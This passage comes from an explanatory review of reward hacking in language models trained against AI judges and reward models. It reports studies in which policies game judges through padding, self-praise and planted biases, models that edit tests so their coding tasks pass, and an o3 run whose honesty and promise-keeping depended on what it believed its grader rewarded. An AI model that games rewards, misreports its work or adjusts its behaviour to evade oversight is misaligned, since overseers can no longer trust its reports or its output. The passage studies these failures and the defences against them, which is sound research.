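Two annotators then compared 100 lines from each model with the real lines, without knowing which was which, and either chose the more natural and appropriate one or called a tie.

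| Training | Log-probability of human lines | Win rate against human lines |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's scores | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on human lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood of human lines, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. Yet the judge-trained models won no comparisons with human lines. The model trained on likelihood with reasoning did about as well as the human lines, but its lead over ordinary fine-tuning is too small to mean much with 100 samples.

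The log-probabilities are weaker evidence than the win rates. A fall from −3.56 to −10.2 makes the human wording more than 700 times less likely, but reinforcement learning often concentrates a policy on a few ways of saying something, so even a policy that always answered well could give a low probability to someone else's wording. The annotators' choices rule out that explanation here.

The judge-trained models learned to write very long replies full of reassurance. They repeated details from the conversation, sometimes copying whole turns, and asked unnecessary clarifying questions. Some put several alternative lines in parentheses, which probably helped them score well on completeness because a reply that covers many possibilities is more likely to include what the person actually said. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of these habits with filters and a reward based on length, but new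 ones appeared. Claude Opus 4.5 was less easily misled by such habits.

This result may not fully apply to chat assistants. The task was to write a likely human line, and an assistant has a different job. A patient explanation of ordinary wear would help the tenant even if few people would write it. The judge was also no larger than the policy, and neither of its criteria penalised padding. Lee and colleagues found that people preferred a policy trained directly on a judge's scores to the original, so this kind of training does not always fail.

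The test was easier than judging an assistant in one respect, though, because the judge had a real human reply to compare against, which a judge of open-ended advice usually lacks. The annotators also chose the more appropriate line, not the one closest to the human original. The result is good evidence that a judge with a correlation above 0.5 on ordinary lines can still be unsafe to train against, but weak evidence of how often a strong judge would fail.

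### How soon a policy exploits a bias

In normal training, several biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of each reply. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting biases of their own. One judge scored each reply against a rubric. Another checked only for a planted feature, such as a sentence in which the reply praises itself. The policy's reward was:

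proxy reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

A self-praising reply with a rubric score of 0.5 therefore received 1.0, more than a plain reply with a rubric score of 0.9. The researchers could track the rubric score separately, but it was still a model's judgement and could contain biases they had not planted.

One study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering health questions. Qwen3.5-27B was the only judge. Each of the eight runs had one planted bias, and six led to reward hacking.

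Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the step at which two measures were both past their thresholds: the gap between the proxy reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring replies with the planted feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common starting step.

| Planted preference | Task | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
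| Particular words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Blessing phrases | Instructions | None | – |
| Three-part format | Health | None | – |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with successful replies during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 10% of successful replies and 18% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.5. Within each task, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Training towards good replies also reinforces any feature that is more common in them, so the policy soon produces it often enough to collect the bonus. The same training discourages features that are more common in poor replies, which delays hacking.

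How rare a feature is probably matters too. GRPO can reward a feature only when some reply in the group contains it. If one reply in 1,000 does, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 will include an example. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why the policy did not exploit two biases, and think longer training might have changed the result. A short trial run can therefore end before the policy starts to exploit a judge's worst bias.

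Once hacking began, the feature usually spread fast. The exception was the three-part format, which was hard for the small policy, Qwen3-4B, to write. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The planted biases also made the policies worse at their actual tasks. On HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, training without a planted bias raised the starting model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. On a strict test of instruction-following, the starting model scored 31.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias.

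On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares replies, however, the policy that had learned self-praise from the instruction tasks scored 10.5, above the 8.5 of the policy trained without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model judging the test favoured the learned habits. A developer who relied on such a test could miss the damage.

The same team built an agent to find hacking in training logs. It has access to the prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bias or the separate rubric score. It compares early replies with late ones, produces a hypothesis about what has changed, counts examples of the change, and narrows down when it began. Across the six hacked runs, its best version's estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps. The same underlying model running in Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by an average of 33.

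Simpler monitors examined one training step at a time, including the policy's written reasoning. They missed three of the six cases, and showing them the scores did not help. A single self-praising reply can look harmless, so the change over time is the better clue. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison measured detection timing but not false alarms. Each run had only one planted bias, while a real judge may have many.

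### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case in a released assistant. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

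The rise in mentions of goblins was larger with GPT-5.4, and their distribution gave a clue to the cause. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language and enthusiasm for science. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI calls it a reward signal but does not say how it worked, so it may have been a prompted judge, a trained reward model or something else.

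The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by almost the same proportion in samples without those instructions as in samples with them. This is plausible because both kinds of reply come from the same weights, so an update that makes a goblin metaphor more likely in one context can make it more likely in others.

The habit also spread through reused data. Developers often fine-tune a model on replies that an earlier version wrote. If those replies mention goblins more often than before, the new model learns to do the same, even without a reward for it. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

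A reward model trained on preference data can learn to reward a tic that the judge let through, even after the developer has fixed the judge. Another developer who downloads the dataset inherits the problem without having used that judge.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction not to use them in Codex, its coding tool.

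The evidence is good but less clean than in the planted-bias experiments. OpenAI does not report retraining a model with and without the reward, so it is unknown how much the reward, transfer between contexts and reused data each contributed. The case was also unusually easy to spot because anyone can count mentions of goblins. It takes judgement to recognise a small rise in overconfident advice or in flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

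### A habit or a search for reward

A policy can learn to mention goblins or praise itself without representing the judge at all, because training only has to make those words more likely. A more capable model might learn a broader strategy of working out what will score well and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as how far a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader might be a reward model, a test or a monitor.

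Training with a judge that rewards self-praise can produce a policy that praises itself out of fixed habit or one that does so to get reward. Both behave the same way until the model comes to believe that the judge penalises self-praise, at which point only the reward-seeking policy stops.

To test whether a model puts the grader ahead of users, Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Simply telling a model what the grader wants is a poor test, since the model may not believe the claim or may recognise the test. One copy of a model learned from the documents that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while a second copy learned the reverse. The model is putting the grader first if its style follows the grader's supposed preference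 in both copies.

Teaching both preferences at once is important because, if the documents described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might reasonably assume that users shared it. To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, but it often failed for the model trained to please users.

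They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

A further test measured honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then giving it a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one favoring completing the task at any cost and the other favoring honesty.

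| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if the grader wants completion | Breaks promise if the grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could behave very honestly, but its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report.

Learning to exploit a reward may encourage this broader tendency. The team tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model seems to have learned more than how to edit them. In the same comparison, Kimi K2.5 showed a much smaller rise, from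 2 points to 15.

None of this shows that training on dialogue judgements produces reward-seeking. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, where passing a test is an obvious goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with context, and suggest that a model might follow simple rules about pleasing users in ordinary chat but think about its grader when coding. Fine-tuning on false documents could also have side effects that their checks missed.

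If reward-seeking did arise in a chat assistant, it would be harder to remove than a verbal habit like the goblins, which a developer can find by searching the logs and remove by filtering the data and training again. A reward-seeking assistant might give the tenant sound advice whenever it expected a careful judge, so the logs would show nothing wrong. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that penalising its bad replies could mainly teach it which situations are graded, without changing what it is trying to achieve.

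## Making a judge harder to exploit

A developer can use a stronger judge, look for exploitable flaws before training, change the criteria, or limit how far training moves the policy. Correcting for position or length when labelling also helps, but only with biases the developer already knows about. Most tests of these defences come from medicine, science and mathematics, where checking a reply is easier than in open dialogue.

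### Stronger judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a stronger judge helps when the reward comes from a rubric. Their reward puts the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring the minus signs on the weights of unwanted features:

reward = (weight of wanted features present + weight of unwanted features absent) / total weight

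The tenant's rubric had weights of 5 for explaining ordinary wear, 3 for suggesting a next step and −2 for repeating a question. Reply A meets the first two criteria and earns 2 points for not repeating a question, so it scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1. Reply B scores 0, or 0.5 if one of its eight facts covers ordinary wear.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical questions and, separately, on science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong judge (gpt-oss-120b) in each field. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reference score. On replies from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

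Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. If the training judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
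|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (gpt-oss-120b) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the medical run with the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent new progress was therefore false by the panel's standard. Larger policies did not help, since the rate rose by about 25 percentage points with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then fell to 27.7. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6.

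Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted the right topic in place of the specific claim. For example, a judge scoring the tenant's replies might give credit for explaining ordinary wear when the reply only mentions the word "wear".

The panel could share some of these mistakes, because its members are also language models. In a separate check against medical and science experts, the panel's members and the strong judge all scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement, while the weak judge scored about 75. A policy can therefore exploit one judge much more than another even when the two differ by only about 5 points on an ordinary agreement test.

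### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse replies if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the final model from the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel's judges preferred the final model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

Without the rubric, the judges also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. After training, the replies were almost three times as long and contained more false claims.

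The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. A policy trained on such a rubric for the tenant could get full marks by covering deposits, wear, inspections, letters and courts at length, even if she could no longer find the advice she needed.

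The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the team did not train another policy on rubrics with more penalties. HealthBench provides some support. Doctors wrote its rubrics, and 22.5% of the weight goes to correctness and avoiding faults. Judges with and without the rubric agreed on the better reply for 58.5% of prompts there, compared with 27.8% for the original rubrics. However, the judges without a rubric were instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which may have made them harsher on the trained model than people would be.

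### Auditing the judge and the policy together

A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers is not necessarily harder to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared two related judges of mathematics answers. On hard problems, the more accurate judge (97.9%) was exploited in all three runs, and the other (93.3%) in only one. The more accurate judge was better at marking real attempts but more likely to accept some answers that contained no mathematics.

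A policy can be rewarded for a flaw only if it produces the flawed reply and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a flaw's exposure as:

exposure = how often the policy produces it × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose the policy produces one kind of bad answer in 2% of its replies and the judge accepts 60% of those answers. Its exposure, the share of all replies that are bad in this way and accepted, is 1.2%. A second kind appears in 0.5% of replies and the judge accepts 95% of them, so its exposure is 0.475%. With 256 replies in each training step, the first kind earns a reward about three times per step and the second about once. The policy should exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the second would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

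To measure exposure before training, Lyu and colleagues gave each judge 14 known kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems and counted how many it accepted. They then sampled 4,000 replies from the starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and counted how often each kind appeared. They trained this policy with GRPO in 36 main runs across seven judges.

In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

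The original model almost never produced these answers, and policies without added examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on data in which the 14 kinds together made up about a quarter of the examples. In six further runs they added only two kinds, at 3% to 3.8% in total, and exposure again predicted the first exploit every time. The results are good evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first, but the starting policies were artificial, so the results don't show how often a policy would begin producing such answers by itself.

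Fixing the most exposed flaw may not gain a developer much time. In two runs, the researchers made the judge reject the first answer the policy had exploited, and the policy found another flaw only 10 to 20 steps later than before. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. Once most replies use that exploit, they earn similar rewards, and a flaw that the judge accepts even more often can take over. A developer would need to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

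All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early replies to hard problems and almost two-thirds of replies to easy ones. GRPO compares each reply with others to the same problem, so a worthless answer that the judge accepted received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. This suggests that prompts on which the policy rarely scores highly deserve particular attention.

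An audit of a dialogue judge would need a list of suspected flaws and a way to count each one. For example, a developer could count replies that contain self-praise and measure how often the judge prefers them to the same replies with the praise removed. Overconfident advice would be harder to count, and the audit would not cover flaws missing from the list.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same tricks at every training step. If one criterion rewards good organisation, for example, the policy may learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly omits some of the criteria from the reward at each step, typically 30% or 50%, and always keeps at least three. It scores all replies to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

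Randomly dropping criteria makes a lead on one criterion vary more than an equal lead spread across several, without changing which reply is ahead on average. Suppose one reply leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both replies lead by 2 points on average. But the first reply's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The model should therefore be slower to learn tricks that satisfy one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not established that it explains their results.

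They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's replies to questions from separate benchmarks. The table shows the average of these grades over steps 400 to 600, after hacking had begun.

| Benchmark and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
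| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA (science), 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA (science), 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA (science), 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping too much can lower scores. On the medical questions, a 60% dropout rate gave a score half a point below no dropout.

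Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On the science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak when trained without dropout and 16.4 points when trained with half the criteria dropped. The peak without dropout was 67.5 and the late average with dropout was 57.4, so a developer who could recognise the peak would get a higher score by stopping there than by training on with dropout.

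Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which makes dropping criteria at random less effective. If three criteria all reward the same summary, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of subject and model size.

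Most of these results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with ordinary dropout, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. The first run gives the largest medical gain in the table, but the second would show no gain. The science results for the largest model are more convincing, because both dropout rates improved the score by more than 6 points.

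### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropping criteria cannot add one that is missing. RubricArmor, which a different team describes in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looks for omissions before training starts. A language model writes a rubric for a user's query, and then the system repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes a reply meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and names the reply's defect.
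2. A judge checks that the reply does get full marks. Another model, which cannot see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. If both checks succeed, a repair model revises the rubric.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the bad reply now loses marks and a reviewer model finds the other valid criteria intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change. The attacker might write the tenant a reply that explains ordinary wear and suggests asking for a bill, but invents a deadline that passed last week. The repaired rubric could then include a criterion requiring deadlines to be accurate.

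RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better reply a higher score in 77.1% of pairs with known preferences, averaged over nine test sets. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and rubrics written in one attempt reached 70.1%. The improvement over one-attempt rubrics was about 13 points on one set of mathematics questions but 4 points on ordinary chat. This may be because the attacker can identify a wrong calculation more reliably than a poor tone.

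Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad reply. RubricArmor's rubrics had few more criteria than the originals, so the gain came mainly from better criteria.

The training test is closer to open dialogue than most of the evidence on these defences. The researchers trained three small policies on 2,000 real user queries from WildChat, with GPT-4.1-mini checking responses against the criteria. GPT-4.1 judged the policies on three general benchmarks, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with one-attempt rubrics and 33.6% after training with RubricArmor's.

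These results show better scores from a model judge, but people did not compare the policies. The paper also doesn't track a reference score through training, so its evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking is indirect. The attacker, the repairer and the models that check the defect and the revision all used the same underlying model. If that model tends to rate flattering replies highly, it may not count flattery as a defect, in which case the finished rubric would not penalise it.

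### Penalties and ensembles

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, whatever the reason for the move. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty can limit reward hacking but does not correct the reward model's errors. An unusually clear reply to the tenant and an unusually flattering one incur the same penalty if the policy has moved equally far to write them. Mahmoud and colleagues used a KL penalty in all their runs, and the policies still exploited the weak judge. A stronger penalty might have limited the damage, but it would also have held back real improvements.

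An ensemble combines several reward models or judges in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose five reward models all give one reply a score of 2, while another reply gets 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The average is 2 for both replies, but the median is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average leaves the first at 2 and lowers the second to 0. Both of these more cautious rules rank the first reply above the one that a single model overrates.

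Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models on summaries and on conversations with a helpful assistant, using scores from larger models as the reference. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and worked best when each member was pretrained separately. Members that shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning tended to overrate the same replies. Even the best ensembles did not stop the dialogue policy from overusing formulaic answer formats, because every member gave those formats high scores.

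*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes this limit mathematically. If the members' errors average out to zero, the policy's true reward approaches the best attainable value at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of members. Using four times as many members therefore roughly halves the shortfall. If the members share a bias, adding more moves the policy towards the one that is best for the biased reward.

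The same problem appears with prompted judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using the probability that a judge would call its answer correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed in longer training while the reward kept rising. Averaging four judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The policy found ways to insist it was right that most of the judges accepted.

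Showing the judge the correct answer on a few prompts worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers for 10% of prompts and fell slightly when it had them for only 1%. The nearest equivalent in dialogue might be to have a housing lawyer write notes on a small share of the questions. That could help the judge spot false legal claims, but there is no evidence yet that it would stop a policy from exploiting the judge's preferences in tone or length.

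### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping ends training when a reference score from people or stronger judges stops improving, and uses that score to choose which version of the policy to keep. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping early can avoid the collapse but leaves the judge's flaw in place, so a later run against the same judge could still exploit it. Unlike a KL penalty, early stopping responds to a measured loss of quality, but it works only if the reference score can detect that loss.

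The proxy reward is no substitute. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, long after the panel's score had peaked. Running the panel at every check is expensive, so the team developed a signal that uses only the policy itself:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten replies to each test question.
2. Measure the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those replies with the rubric in the prompt.
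3. Measure it again without the rubric, and subtract the first figure from the second.

Mahmoud and colleagues define the self-internalization gap as the average without the rubric minus the average with it. If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The developer stops training when the gap stops moving towards zero.

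The signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four main runs. In every run, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer can calculate the signal without an outside judge.

However, the signal measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric rated the resulting model below the original. A reference score for early stopping must therefore include judgements of the whole reply, preferably from people, as well as the score on the training criteria.

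### Fresh labels on current replies

Unlike a KL penalty or early stopping, new human labels can correct the reward itself. D2PO used new labels to update its discriminator during training. A developer can also work in rounds. In each round, people compare replies from the current policy, and the developer retrains the reward model with these comparisons before training the policy again.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this process on general instructions. Instead of people, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled replies to 1,000 instructions in each round, and the team trained much smaller reward models on its labels.

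In the first round, the reference score collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round it no longer collapsed, and the small reward model's scores were closer to the reference scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on all the labels from every round worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, gave lower reference scores. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did little better than using the latest one, although it helped more when the reward models were larger.

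One reward model supplied both the labels and the reference score, as in the 2022 experiments, so the results don't account for errors in the labels. New labels from the original judge would add the policy's latest replies to the preference data, but they would still reflect that judge's biases.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by starting each round from the original fine-tuned model. Policies that continued from the previous round's version often failed to recover, even with newer labels, if that version had already exploited its reward model. A developer who discovers reward hacking should therefore correct the reward and restart from a version saved before the hacking began, which may lose some real progress.

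## Whether people prefer the resulting models

After a developer has labelled pairs with a judge, fitted a reward model and trained a policy, they can test the process in three ways. The first is label accuracy, which is how often the judge chooses the reply that people chose. The second is reward-model accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives that reply the higher score on pairs kept out of its training. In the third test, people choose between replies from the finished models. Only this test evaluates the assistant that users will get, but it is the most expensive because the developer has to train a policy first.

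The three tests can give different results. Lee and colleagues labelled pairs of summaries twice, once with a short prompt and once with a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. They then trained a reward model and a policy on each set of labels.

| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward-model accuracy | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Human win rate, one policy against the other | 41% | 59% |

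The better labels produced a less accurate reward model but a policy that people preferred. This comparison covers only one pair of policies, so it doesn't show that reward-model accuracy and human preference usually give conflicting results.

Accuracy leaves out at least two things that affect training. The first is the size of the reward gaps. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the KL-penalised objective as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting model. The second is whether the errors are random or consistent. Every wrongly ranked pair lowers accuracy equally, but a consistent bias does more harm in training than random mistakes do.

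### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. Its categories include factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most categories, the reward model scores one good reply and three worse ones for each prompt, and gets a point if the good reply scores highest, so random guessing would give 25%.

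The benchmark predicted best-of-N results well. The team had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 replies to prompts from seven other tests, and the results correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests of knowledge and skill. Four of the 17 show the pattern:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
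|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on the starting policy | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on the starting policy, lower score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on the starting policy, lowest score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the two having come from different models. Among reward models built on Tülu models and trained on suitable prompts, those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 69 produced policies with similar scores, from 59.5 to 60.7. Developers could therefore use the benchmark to identify very poor reward models but not to rank the decent ones. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

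Best-of-16 selection may be easier to predict because the reward model scores only replies from the starting model, so staleness is not a problem.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found an even sharper contrast between two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. They used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, while the average score of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

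Lai and colleagues suspect that RRM-32B often chose the correct reply for unsound reasons. In their example, a user froze while giving a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but only because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained on that judge's verdicts could earn reward by adding bullets without writing kinder replies. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

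The two judges differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not certain. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and decided whether other judges' reasons matched them. It had the lowest rate of unsound reasons, at 5.6%, which may partly reflect agreement with its own writing.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested which policies people preferred, which neither of the experiments above did. The researchers had nine popular reward models each score 16 replies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the reply a reward model scored highest with one of the others, and used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. The copies then went on Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous replies.

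After 12,190 votes, four of the nine trained models were clearly ahead of the original Llama and one was slightly ahead. The other four were 2 to 6 points behind the original, which is within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-ranked of the nine. The best model scored 1216 against the original's 1178, a 38-point lead that on Arena's scale means winning about 55% of comparisons.

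Among these nine reward models, those with higher scores on the first version of RewardBench tended to produce models that people ranked lower. Accuracy on individual human votes from Arena was the best predictor of the human ranking, and a reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the ranking better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. They found an overall correlation of 0.77 between benchmark and human ranking, but with only nine models the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.95.

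*RewardBench 2* and Frick's team measured different outcomes with different training methods, so their results can't be combined into one rule. Later evidence from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is no more encouraging. Rankings from two existing benchmarks had rank correlations of only 0.03 and 0.14 with results after PPO, and the paper's own benchmark reached 0.37.

### People's choices between RLAIF and RLHF

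The early evidence for RLAIF comes largely from human evaluations by Lee and colleagues. They trained small PaLM 2 models on pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using either the original human labels or labels from PaLM 2 Large. Because the replies were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the labels better than most.

For helpfulness, raters ranked several policies' replies to the same conversation, without ties. For harmlessness, they judged each reply separately, because many replies were equally safe. The researchers collected about 2,000 sets of replies across dialogue and summarisation, with three raters for each set. The raters agreed reasonably well, at 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The table also shows results after a statistical correction for length.

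| Human result | Uncorrected | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: RLAIF beats the starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLHF beats the starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF beats RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
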